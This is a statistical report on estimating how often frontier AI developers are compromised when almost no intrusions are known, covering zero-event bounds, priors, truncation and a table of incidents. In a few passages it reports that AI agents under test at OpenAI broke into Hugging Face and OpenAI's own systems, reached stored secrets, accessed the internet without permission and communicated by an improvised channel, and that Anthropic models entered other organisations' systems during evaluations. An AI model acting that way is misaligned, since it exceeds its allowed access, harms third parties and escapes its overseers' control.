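# Estimating how often AI developers are compromised when almost no intrusions are known

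## From counting intrusions to an annual probability

A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Much of its value is in the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Criminal groups, dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to steal them. Estimating the chance that one of them succeeds in a given year is an ordinary risk estimation problem, like estimating how often pumps fail or houses catch fire. But there are few such firms and few years of observation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

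Several groups want an annual probability anyway. Developers' security teams have to decide how much protection is enough, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote its 2024 report on securing model weights partly to help them update their threat models. Without a figure, security commitments tend to stay vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for this and asked for a quantitative threshold that its containment measures should meet. Insurers need a probability to set a premium, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an assessable probability and severity among its six criteria for an insurable risk. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues for a specialised insurer that would cover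 a few major developers against catastrophic risks. An insurer with so few clients would almost certainly have to price each one separately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects insurers always to struggle to price a related risk, the criminal misuse of AI systems, as they have with cyber attacks. Governments could use the figure too. A separate RAND report describes a government programme that would authorise developers for federal use and an industry consortium that would certify compliant firms, and anyone running either scheme would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. A compromise could also do harm beyond the firm, since a rival state that stole the weights could, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), erase potentially years of technological advantage.

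### Rates and firm-years

An estimate of how often AI developers are compromised needs a definition of "compromise" that specifies who got in, what they reached and how anyone knows. Estimates that use different definitions measure different things.

Exposure is measured in firm-years, with one firm observed for one year counting as one firm-year. A developer that joined the frontier eighteen months ago contributes 1.5. The running example here is five developers observed for four years, or 20 firm-years, with zero confirmed thefts of model weights by a state. Twenty developers observed for one year would also make 20 firm-years, and the two records are interchangeable for the simplest calculations.

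The rate, written λ, is the expected number of compromises per firm-year. A rate of 0.05 means one compromise per 20 firm-years on average, though any particular 20 firm-years may have none.

### The Poisson process

To convert a rate into a probability, an analyst needs a model of how events are distributed over time. The simplest is the Poisson process, which treats events as random and makes two main assumptions. The first is that the rate is constant, so a firm is as likely to be compromised in one month as in any other. The second is that events are independent, so a compromise at one firm, or in one month, doesn't change the chance of another.

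Both assumptions are doubtful for intrusions. The rate may shift as attackers and defences change, and an operation against a shared supplier can compromise several firms at once. Leung and colleagues make the independence of losses a separate criterion of insurability, because a large book of policies steadies an insurer's results only if the policies do not all pay out together. The Poisson process is still the place to start, because its arithmetic is simple and it gives a baseline for measuring the effect of a changing rate or a cluster of attacks.

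The central formula is the chance of seeing nothing. Cut an exposure of T firm-years into n equal slices, so thin that two compromises practically never fall in the same one. The chance of a compromise in any one slice is about λT/n, and the chance of none is 1 − λT/n. Because the slices are independent, the chance that all n of them stay quiet is the product, (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner, that product approaches a limit:

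P(no compromise in T firm-years) = e^(−λT)

where e is the constant 2.718… Setting T to 1 gives the chance that one firm gets through one year untouched. The annual compromise probability is whatever remains:

p = 1 − e^(−λ)

For small rates, p and λ are nearly equal, so people often use them interchangeably, but the difference grows with the rate. At one expected compromise per year, the annual probability is only 63%, because some years have two or three compromises and others have none. The formula λ = −ln(1 − p) converts a probability back to a rate.

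If k firms each have rate λ, their combined rate is kλ, and the chance that at least one is compromised during the year is 1 − e^(−kλ). Multiplying together each firm's chance of avoiding compromise, 1 − p, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the same answer, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If λ is 0.05, one firm's annual probability of compromise is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. The probability that at least one of five firms is compromised is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, in one year and 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, over the whole four years. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 63% may therefore hold the same belief, because the first is describing a single firm in a single year and the second is describing all five firms over four years. Two probabilities of compromise can be compared only when it is clear which firms and what period each one covers.

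The remaining 37% is the chance that all 20 firm-years pass with nothing to report. The table gives the same quantities for other rates.

| Rate λ per firm-year | One firm, one year | At least one of five firms, one year | No compromise in 20 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 22% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 39% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 63% | 1.8% |

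The method also works if the five firms are not equally exposed, because the analyst can add up their separate rates. If one firm with weak security has an annual rate of 0.21 and four with strong security have rates of 0.01 each, the combined rate is 0.25, the same as for five firms at 0.05. The chance of a theft somewhere in the group is again 22% a year, and the chance of four years without one is again 37%. But the weak firm's annual probability of a theft is 19%, and each strong firm's is 1%. An analyst cannot tell the two situations apart from a record of zero thefts. The uneven one is probably closer to the truth, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an industry in which some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders while others have made no public security commitment.

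### What a quiet record is worth

At a rate of 0.05, the group has a more than one-in-five chance of a theft in any given year, which most people would find alarming. It also has a more than one-in-three chance of going four years without one. Anyone who concluded from those four years that the danger was slight would be wrong, but the record would contain no evidence of the mistake.

The absence of recorded intrusions is weak evidence of a low rate, though how weak depends on which rates are being compared. By the last column of the table, a record of zero is 2.2 times as likely at a rate of 0.01 as at 0.05. That favours the lower rate about as strongly as one toss landing heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one. Between 0.005 and 0.01 the ratio is only 1.1, so the record barely helps to choose between them. But a record of zero is some 45 times as likely at 0.01 as at 0.20. Four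 years without a recorded intrusion therefore come close to ruling out the highest rates in the table, but do little to distinguish between the lower ones.

Medical researchers have long faced this problem in drug trials that report no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events cannot show a treatment to be harmless, and gives the rule of three, a quick way to estimate the highest rate still plausible after such a result. It also tells reviewers to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly it looked for harm. The number of patients and the length of follow-up measure exposure, and 20 firm-years is very little exposure. Detection is a harder problem for stolen weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that has taken a copy has good reason to keep quiet. The formula e^(−λT) gives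 the probability that no theft happened, but the record includes only thefts that somebody found and confirmed.

### Prior and posterior

When the data provide so little information, the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. Bayesian statisticians express that belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before seeing the data. The posterior is the updated distribution after seeing the data. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the prior weight on each possible rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

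Suppose an analyst considers only two rates possible, 0.01 and 0.05 intrusions per firm-year, and thinks them equally likely. After 20 firm-years with no recorded intrusion, the weights become 69% and 31%, and the annual probability for one firm falls from 2.9% to 2.2%. A colleague who starts with equal weights on 0.05 and 0.20 and applies the same rule to the same record goes from 11.5% to 5.5%, which is still two and a half times the analyst's estimate. Real priors usually spread over a continuous range of rates, but the updating works the same way.

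### Censoring and truncation

Records of this kind can be incomplete in two ways that are easy to confuse, and the remedies differ.

Right censoring occurs when observation stops before the event does. If one of the five developers was watched for four years without a theft, the analyst knows only that its time to first theft exceeds four years. The firm stays in the data, and its four years count as exposure. The formula for zero events handles this correctly. As long as observation stopped for a reason unrelated to the firm's risk, censoring makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

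Right truncation removes a case from the data altogether. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates this with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, used to study how long patients lived after their first symptoms. A patient who fell ill on 20 March could enter the sample only by dying in under 16 days, and one who fell ill on 31 March only by dying in under 5. Patients who would die later are absent, and nothing in the sample shows that they are missing. Averaging the delays would therefore make the disease seem to kill faster than it did.

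Much of the statistical work on this problem came out of the AIDS epidemic. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* describes studies of people infected by blood transfusions, in which researchers could identify only those who had developed AIDS before the study ended. Patients with short incubation periods were therefore over-represented. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data*, described the general pattern, in which researchers learn of a case only when the second of two events occurs and then work out the date of the first.

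When a victim discovers an intrusion late, forensic work can still establish when the intruder got in. The discovery delay is the time from entry to the moment the case reaches the analyst's data. If a state copied a developer's weights in June of the fourth year and the developer found out eighteen months later, a count made at the end of the fourth year would miss the theft. Because such intrusions are missing from the data, counts for recent years are too low and the delays recorded so far are shorter than typical ones.

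*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists censoring and right truncation as separate biases, and the difference matters in the running example. An analyst who writes "no theft in four years" beside a firm's name is treating the firm as censored. If a theft has happened but nobody has found it yet, the entry is false, and some of the 20 firm-years entered in the formula as theft-free were not. More careful Poisson arithmetic will not fix this. The analyst needs an estimate of how long discovery takes, which has to come from discovered cases.

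### Five ways to proceed

An analyst with 20 firm-years of data and no confirmed theft could defend any of five approaches. The first is to report only an upper bound, the highest rate that the record does not rule out at a stated confidence level. The second is Bayesian, which means choosing a prior, updating it on the record and publishing the posterior. The third is to estimate the developers' rate partly from the longer histories of comparable firms. The fourth, for analysts who distrust every available record, is to ask experts, using a structured procedure to collect and combine their judgments. The fifth is to decline to give a single number, on the grounds that the evidence cannot support one.

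The choice among them turns largely on six questions:

- How many of the compromises of recent years has nobody discovered yet?
- Do the most capable intruders stay out of the data for good, because nobody ever catches them?
- Do intrusions arrive in clusters, with one operation hitting several firms?
- Does the rate change from year to year, so that the past is a poor guide to the next twelve months?
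- Can an analyst combine sources that err in different directions, or does combining them only hide the errors?
- If a few enormous losses account for most of the harm, how much does an annual probability tell anyone about the risk?

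## What counts as a compromise, and what is known of AI developers

Any estimate first requires a decision about what counts as a compromise. One possible case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the indictment, which alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of stealing confidential information about Google's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

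An analyst who counts thefts of AI secrets for a foreign power records one case, while one who counts only thefts of model weights records none, because the stolen files concerned the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. Both counts are correct, but the analysts have different data before either chooses a prior or a confidence level. Forecasters of weight theft also have to choose what to count.

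Besides the intruder, the asset and the evidence, a definition has to settle what makes one event.

### Who got in

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic named nation states, state-sponsored actors and company insiders as possible intruders, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned of people who might take a job there under a false identity, and of employees whom outsiders might pressure into sharing secrets.

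These categories overlap, and a case can move between them as evidence comes in. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. Two weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against one of the company's engineers. That evidence supported classifying him only as an insider, because the complaint did not establish that the Saudi government had directed or taken part in the alleged act (National Herald, *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*). Prosecutors then alleged that he had Saudi government support (Kanchwala, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing*) and that a Saudi military official had bought his family's plane tickets (CBS News, 2026,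 *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). These allegations are unproven, but if a court accepts them all, an analyst might move the case from "insider" to "state".

Some intruders are AI agents rather than people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). An analyst studying whether developers control access to their own systems would include this, but one studying theft would probably leave it out because no outsider gained anything from it.

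*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during evaluations. These incidents are serious, but they do not belong in a count of compromises at Anthropic because the victims were the other organisations.

### What they reached

Even without the weights, stolen source code can reveal how a developer trains its models efficiently. Internal messages may contain research plans or nothing of interest, and the theft of customer data mostly affects the customers.

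Accounts of what an intruder reached often differ. According to The Indian Express, an outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both accounts can be true, since employees may well have discussed GPT-4 in those channels. But an analyst would classify the case under "technical secrets" or "internal messages" depending on which account they used.

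The same thing happened with Anthropic in October 2026. Cathedral, a young cybersecurity company, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems and reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which cites the Washington Post. Anthropic said that the affected systems were a limited set used for sales, human resources and IT, and that Cathedral had not reached source code or weights.

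Distillation, which copies a model's capabilities by training another model on its answers, is a harder case. In September 2026 American security agencies said that six China-based firms had used it to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't require entering the developer's systems or accessing the model's weights. If it counted as a compromise, this one announcement would mean that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been compromised. I see no good reason to count it as an intrusion, though a government worried about losing a technological lead might care about it just as much.

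### How anyone knows, and what makes one event

This report grades cases by the strength of their evidence. A case is confirmed if a court, a government or the developer has established or admitted it. It is charged if prosecutors have brought it to court but there is no verdict yet, and reported if the only basis is the press or the intruder's own claim. Cases move up these grades slowly. Ding's case remained "charged" from March 2024 to January 2026, so for 22 months two analysts using the same definition of a compromise could have had counts that differed by one, depending on whether they included charged cases.

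The developer is usually the one that confirms a compromise. It knows its own systems best, but it also has an interest in describing the damage narrowly. The intruder may have the opposite interest. Infobae notes, for example, that Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the American government and to companies, and that an alarming report is good advertising for it.

The analyst also has to decide whether to count firms, campaigns (one operation by one intruder, which can hit several firms) or incidents. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that the attackers reached some partly built models in the earlier one. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how a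 key that Fireworks had exposed then gave an attacker access to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The same breach led to data theft at Uber and Notion. In total, four firms were affected, in what may have been one campaign. The attacker also placed a tampered copy of an Anthropic extension in Cursor's marketplace, but no breach at Anthropic itself was reported, so the extension alone is not a reason to count Anthropic as compromised.

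Related events can be hard to divide into separate incidents. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026, a security alert flagged related activity on 27 June, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. An analyst could reasonably count these events as one incident or several. The table below counts them as one because the agents used the same improvised way of communicating throughout.

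### The public record

Two further cases involve leaked weights. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing with researchers who applied for access, appeared on a public internet forum. In January 2024 a model by Mistral, a French developer, appeared online, and its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks came from people who had been allowed to have the weights, so neither required breaking into the developer.

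The table sets these beside the other main cases known by the end of November 2026.

| When | Developer | Who got in | What they reached | How it became known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Google | Employee, convicted of acting for China | Secrets of AI data centres | Indictment, March 2024; conviction, January 2026 | U.S. Department of Justice; The Indian Express |
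| 2023 | OpenAI | Outsider | Internal messages, with details of GPT-4 | Press reports, July 2024 | The Indian Express |
| March 2023 | Meta | Nobody; a leak after Meta shared the model | LLaMA weights | The copy appeared online | Public copies of the weights |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Nobody; a leak by a customer's employee | Weights of an older model | The copy appeared online | Mistral's chief executive |
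| July 2026 | OpenAI | Its own AI agents | Internal systems and stored secrets | OpenAI's investigation, August 2026 | International Business Times |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Researchers from Hacktron, a security firm | Employee accounts and a code repository | The researchers told OpenAI; press reports, September 2026 | Mint |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Employee, charged | Executive conference room | Staff found the device; charge, October 2026 | U.S. Department of Justice |
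| By early October 2026 | Anthropic | Cathedral, under a bug bounty programme | Business systems and internal messages | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral's report; press reports, late October | TechRadar; Inc. Russia |

The table leaves out accidental exposures, customer data lost by suppliers, and accusations that have appeared only in civil lawsuits, so it is a minimum for any count that aims to include everything.

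### Why authorised tests do not count as hostile events

Hacktron and Cathedral both worked under bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Hacktron wanted to help OpenAI and to earn access to one of its more capable models for security work, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, adds that the researchers stopped once they realised they could read sensitive data.

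Counting successful tests as compromises would make the measured rate depend on how many tests a company invites. If Anthropic doubled its bounties, more researchers would try and more would probably succeed, so its measured rate of compromise would rise even if no spy or criminal had changed anything. A developer that banned outside testing would have a lower measured rate without being any more secure.

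Tests also differ from hostile intrusions because testers report their break-ins to get paid, while spies keep quiet about theirs. An analyst who counted the two together would overestimate how often developers discover intrusions. A successful test tends to lower later risk too, because the developer repairs the weakness. For example, OpenAI revoked the affected access, and Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers had confirmed the repairs.

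The tests still provide some evidence about how likely an attempt is to succeed, which is one factor in the rate of compromise, but they don't measure how often hostile intruders try.

Cathedral's case is harder to classify than Hacktron's. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* describes Cathedral's work as authorised testing, but Anthropic says the company broke the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. I would still count the case as a test, because Cathedral took part in the programme and reported what it had found, and the dispute is about how complete its report was. An analyst who thinks that breaking the rules ends the authorisation would count it as hostile.

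### Three counts from one record

The running example covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Excluding Mistral leaves seven cases. Ding worked for Google rather than specifically for its AI laboratory, but his case is included because Google DeepMind is part of the same company. The crude rate is the number of cases divided by 20 firm-years, and the last column converts it to an annual probability.

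| Definition of a compromise | Cases that qualify | Count | Crude rate per firm-year | One firm, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state stole weights, and the theft is confirmed | None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A hostile person took technical secrets from the developer, and the theft is confirmed | OpenAI 2023, Google | 2 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Anyone or anything reached non-public material, or weights leaked; charges count as proved | All seven | 7 | 0.35 | 30% |

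For the group of five, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is zero under the narrowest definition, 39% under the middle one and 83% under the broadest. All three rows use the same information, so the differences come entirely from the definitions. The top row shows zero only because the numerator is zero, and that figure is not a believable probability.

After choosing a definition, the analyst still has to decide how to code each case. The middle definition gives two cases because it includes Ding, some of whose alleged uploads fell in 2023. If the analyst dates a compromise by its first day, Ding's falls in May 2022, outside the period, and the count drops to one. If the analyst accepts charges as well as convictions, the recording device raises the count from two to three, and someone who also regards Cathedral as hostile gets four. Reasonable people applying the same definition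 could therefore get crude rates from 0.05 to 0.20 and annual probabilities from about 5% to 18%.

Counting firm-years with a compromise instead of individual incidents makes a smaller difference here. The seven cases in the broadest count fall in only five firm-years, because three of them happened at OpenAI in 2026. The share of firm-years with any compromise is therefore 5 out of 20, or 25%, compared with the 30% that the Poisson formula gives from seven incidents.

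The broader definitions give analysts more events to work with, two or seven instead of none, but these events are of a different kind. To get from the middle definition to thefts of weights by a state, an analyst would need to know what share of hostile intrusions end that way. If it were one in ten, the crude rate of 0.10 would imply 0.01 per firm-year; if it were one in a hundred, it would imply 0.001. Analysts can't tell from the record which share is right, because neither of the two cases ended in a theft of weights. Using the broader count therefore moves the uncertainty from the rate to the share, which still has to be estimated.

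### The running example, and whether its zero holds

The example from here on uses the narrowest definition and covers 2023 to 2026. Its 20 firm-years are slightly rounded up, because xAI was founded partway through 2023 and 2026 is counted as a full year. The few missing months make almost no difference to any of the calculations.

The count matters much more, because a single case would change it from none to one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the period up to December 2025, so only the year since then still needs checking.

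None of the 2026 cases in the table changes the count, which remains zero. OpenAI says that the code repository Hacktron reached does not contain model weights, and people familiar with the company's systems told the Wall Street Journal much the same. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach any weights. The recorder was in a conference room, so a conviction establishing that Saudi Arabia directed the recording would add a second case of espionage on behalf of a state but would not change this count. The OpenAI agents that reached stored secrets were not working for a state, and the published accounts do not describe a theft of weights. The intruders at Fireworks AI reached partly built models, but Fireworks is not one of the five developers, and the intruders in the later attack remain unidentified.

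In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of its weights. The delay might suggest an undisclosed incident, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it was a precaution and that no safety or security incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

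So the count of zero holds for what courts, governments and developers have publicly confirmed. Much of the support for it comes from the developers' own accounts of what intruders did and did not reach. Some OpenAI employees were less confident than the company's public statements suggested. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily.

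## First view: report only the upper bound

A count of zero gives a crude rate of zero, and some people take that rate literally. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, describe a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a speaker called the safety of some gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported one failing.

The first view is to report only an upper limit on the rate of compromise, called a zero-event bound, instead of an estimate of zero. A record with no known intrusions does little to distinguish between the rates below that limit, so defenders of this view hold that anything more precise has to come from evidence outside the record.

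### The rule of three

Treat each firm-year as a trial that either contains a theft or doesn't, and let p be the chance that it does. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without a theft is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the analyst looks for the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any larger p would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, so the analyst rules it out. Solving the equation gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a shortcut, take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to 3:

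p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The Poisson version starts from the chance of seeing no theft in T firm-years, e^(−λT). Setting that to 0.05 gives

λ = 2.996/T

with no approximation. The number 3 comes only from the choice of 95% confidence.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in 1983 with an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces discussion of the rule in medicine back to 1975. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of the 1983 examples. A dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound for the new dye is 3/167,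 or 1.8%, so although it looks safer, its record does not exclude a risk twelve times that of the old dye.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest.

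The rule approximates two older, more exact results. The first is the set of limits for a proportion that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) shows that for zero events their upper limit is the formula above, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The second is the equivalent table for Poisson counts. Garwood's *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* gives upper limits of 3.00 expected events for an observed count of zero, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two.

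### Five developers over four years

With no confirmed theft in 20 firm-years, the upper bound on the rate is 2.996/20, or 0.15 thefts per firm-year. That converts to an annual probability of at most 14% for one firm and 53% for at least one of the five. The Clopper–Pearson formula with n = 20 also gives 14%. The rule of three gives 15% if we read 3/n as a probability, but 14% if we treat it as a rate and convert it.

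A different confidence level would give a different bound from the same record:

| Confidence level | Highest rate not ruled out, per firm-year | One firm, one year | At least one of five firms, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.035 | 3.4% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.12 | 11% | 44% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 14% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.23 | 21% | 68% |

The bound of 0.15 applies to the average rate of the five firms, and to each firm only if all five are equally exposed. An analyst who won't assume equal exposure has to use one developer's own four years, which gives a bound of 2.996/4, or 0.75 thefts a year, and an annual probability of 53%. This matches the figure for the whole group because the zeros are consistent with a single weak firm carrying all of the group's risk. For an insurer pricing cover for one developer, assuming equal exposure therefore lowers the bound from 53% to 14%, but a record of zeros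 provides no evidence for that assumption.

The bound falls slowly as quiet years accumulate. One more quiet year for all five firms would lower it from 0.15 to 0.12, and reaching 0.01 would take 300 firm-years, or 60 years of five firms. Drug researchers can get a low bound sooner by enrolling enough patients. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller that aimed to enrol 1,250 patients within two years, enough for a bound of 2.4 per 1,000 if none of them suffered liver damage. The same approach won't work here because there aren't another 280 frontier AI developers to add. If one theft were discovered in the existing 20 firm-years, Garwood's limit of 4.74 would apply and the bound would rise to 0.24.

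### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not how likely this particular limit is to be correct. Garwood imagined someone using the method in many different situations, each time looking up the observed count in a table and stating that the true mean is below the limit listed there. In the long run, no more than about one in twenty of these statements would be false, though the person would never know which ones.

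Zero thefts in 20 firm-years give an upper bound of 0.15 thefts per firm-year. If the true rate is below 0.15, the bound is correct whatever the count, because a count of zero gives the lowest possible bound. If the true rate is 0.20, the bound is wrong when no thefts are recorded, which has a 1.8% chance of happening.

A 95% upper bound of 0.15 does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.15. The method treats the rate as a fixed but unknown number, and Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* points out that statisticians who work this way can't say what such a number "probably" is. Saying that requires a prior, although Cook shows that a simple one, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives almost the same figure.

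The figure of 0.15 is an upper bound, not an estimate of the rate. At that rate, we would expect three thefts in 20 firm-years, so anyone who takes it as a best guess has to believe that the record of the last four years had only a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. The bound also depends on the length of the record. A developer with one year at the frontier has a bound of 3.0 thefts a year, or an annual probability of 95%, however good its security is. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small series of operations has a higher bound than a large one even if the operation is no more dangerous.

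Analysts may also follow different conventions when they calculate the bound. Some tables split the 5% error between an upper and a lower limit, so McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives 3.69 for zero events instead of 3.00. That would raise the bound here from 0.15 to 0.18. Splitting the error makes little sense when the count is zero, because the lower limit is zero anyway. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, switched to the lower figure in 2004 after users raised this point.

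### Using the bound in further calculations

Most of the criticism concerns what happens when someone needs a number and has only the bound. An insurer that used the bound as its probability would expect to pay out about $14 million a year on a policy that pays $100 million for a theft of weights. *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) calls the standard methods for zero events "unduly pessimistic" and proposes an estimate that minimises the largest expected error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) simplifies that estimate to 2/(5n). For 20 firm-years this gives 0.02, which lowers the insurer's expected payout to about $2 million a year.

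A defender of the bound can accept that 0.15 is a bad estimate, since it was never meant as one, and can also question whether 0.02 is a good one. The chance of a clean record is 67% if the rate is 0.02 and 82% if it is 0.01, so the data do not favour 0.02 over 0.01. The 0.02 figure depends on a decision about which errors to minimise, and an analyst with a different aim would get a different figure.

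Combining several bounds also makes the result more pessimistic, as Quigley and colleagues warn. Suppose that stealing weights takes two steps, getting into the developer's network and then copying the weights out. A developer runs 20 independent tests of each step, and all 40 fail. The bound for each step is 14%, and multiplying the two gives 1.9% for a complete theft. But if both steps had a 14% chance of success, the chance of 40 failures would be 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400, which is a much more cautious standard than the one in 20 the analyst intended. Applying the one-in-20 standard to both sets of tests together gives a bound of about 0.5%, roughly a quarter of the multiplied figure.

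Adding bounds has the same effect. An analyst who calculates an upper bound of 0.75 thefts a year for each of the five developers and adds the results gets 3.75 thefts a year for the group, which implies a 98% chance of at least one theft in any given year. At that rate, the chance of four years without a theft would be about 3 in 10 million. Calculating one bound directly for the quantity that matters avoids this problem, and for the group it gives 0.75 thefts a year. This is easy when all the evidence consists of counts, but much harder when it combines a count, an expert's guess and a range of possible losses.

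Reporting only the upper bound can also distort comparisons. Quigley and colleagues give the example of a hospital where two of 500 feeding tubes had caused complications, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then had a radiologist check every tube, and the next 125 caused none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new policy, six times the old rate, so the policy looks worse despite having no complications. Their own formula gives 0.32%, which suggests a small improvement.

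The same thing happens with the AI developers. Two confirmed thefts of technical secrets in 20 firm-years gave a crude rate of 0.10, while the upper bound for thefts of weights by a state is 0.15. Comparing these figures makes state theft of weights look more common than theft of technical secrets, which is impossible because the second category includes the first. The error comes from comparing a bound with an estimate. Garwood's limit for two events gives an upper bound of 6.30/20, or 0.32, for thefts of secrets, which is above the 0.15 bound for weights.

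Using upper bounds for both policies does not fix the hospital's comparison in the same way. The old policy's bound is 1.3%, still below the new policy's 2.4%, because the new policy has data on only 125 tubes, compared with 500 for the old one. But the hospital may be better off with this unhelpful answer than with the improvement the formula suggests, because even if the radiologist made no difference, the chance of seeing no complications in 125 tubes would be about 60%.

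Winkler and colleagues show that using a cautious upper bound can lead people to underestimate a danger. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. Hers was the first positive result in a screening programme after some 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false alarm rate is estimated with the rule of three, her chance of having the disorder was just under 2%. With the paper's estimate of one false alarm in 14,000, which drew on medical experts, it was about 5%. The upper bound overstated the false alarm rate and so made a real illness look less likely. A developer's security team would make the same mistake if it used an upper bound for the false alarm rate of its monitoring system and then dismissed the first alert as probably false.

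### The case for stopping at the bound

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid instead of conservative, and should report everything they believe about the probability, including what they knew before seeing the data. Browne and Eddings defended methods that don't use a prior in letters replying to the article, published as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002). Browne wrote that an investigator unwilling to choose a prior will still want an upper limit. Eddings preferred to show how well each possible rate fits the data and let readers choose their own cutoff. For zero events, this leads to the same bound but gives it a simpler meaning. If the rate were above 0.15, the clean record would be less than a twentieth as likely as it would be if the rate were zero.

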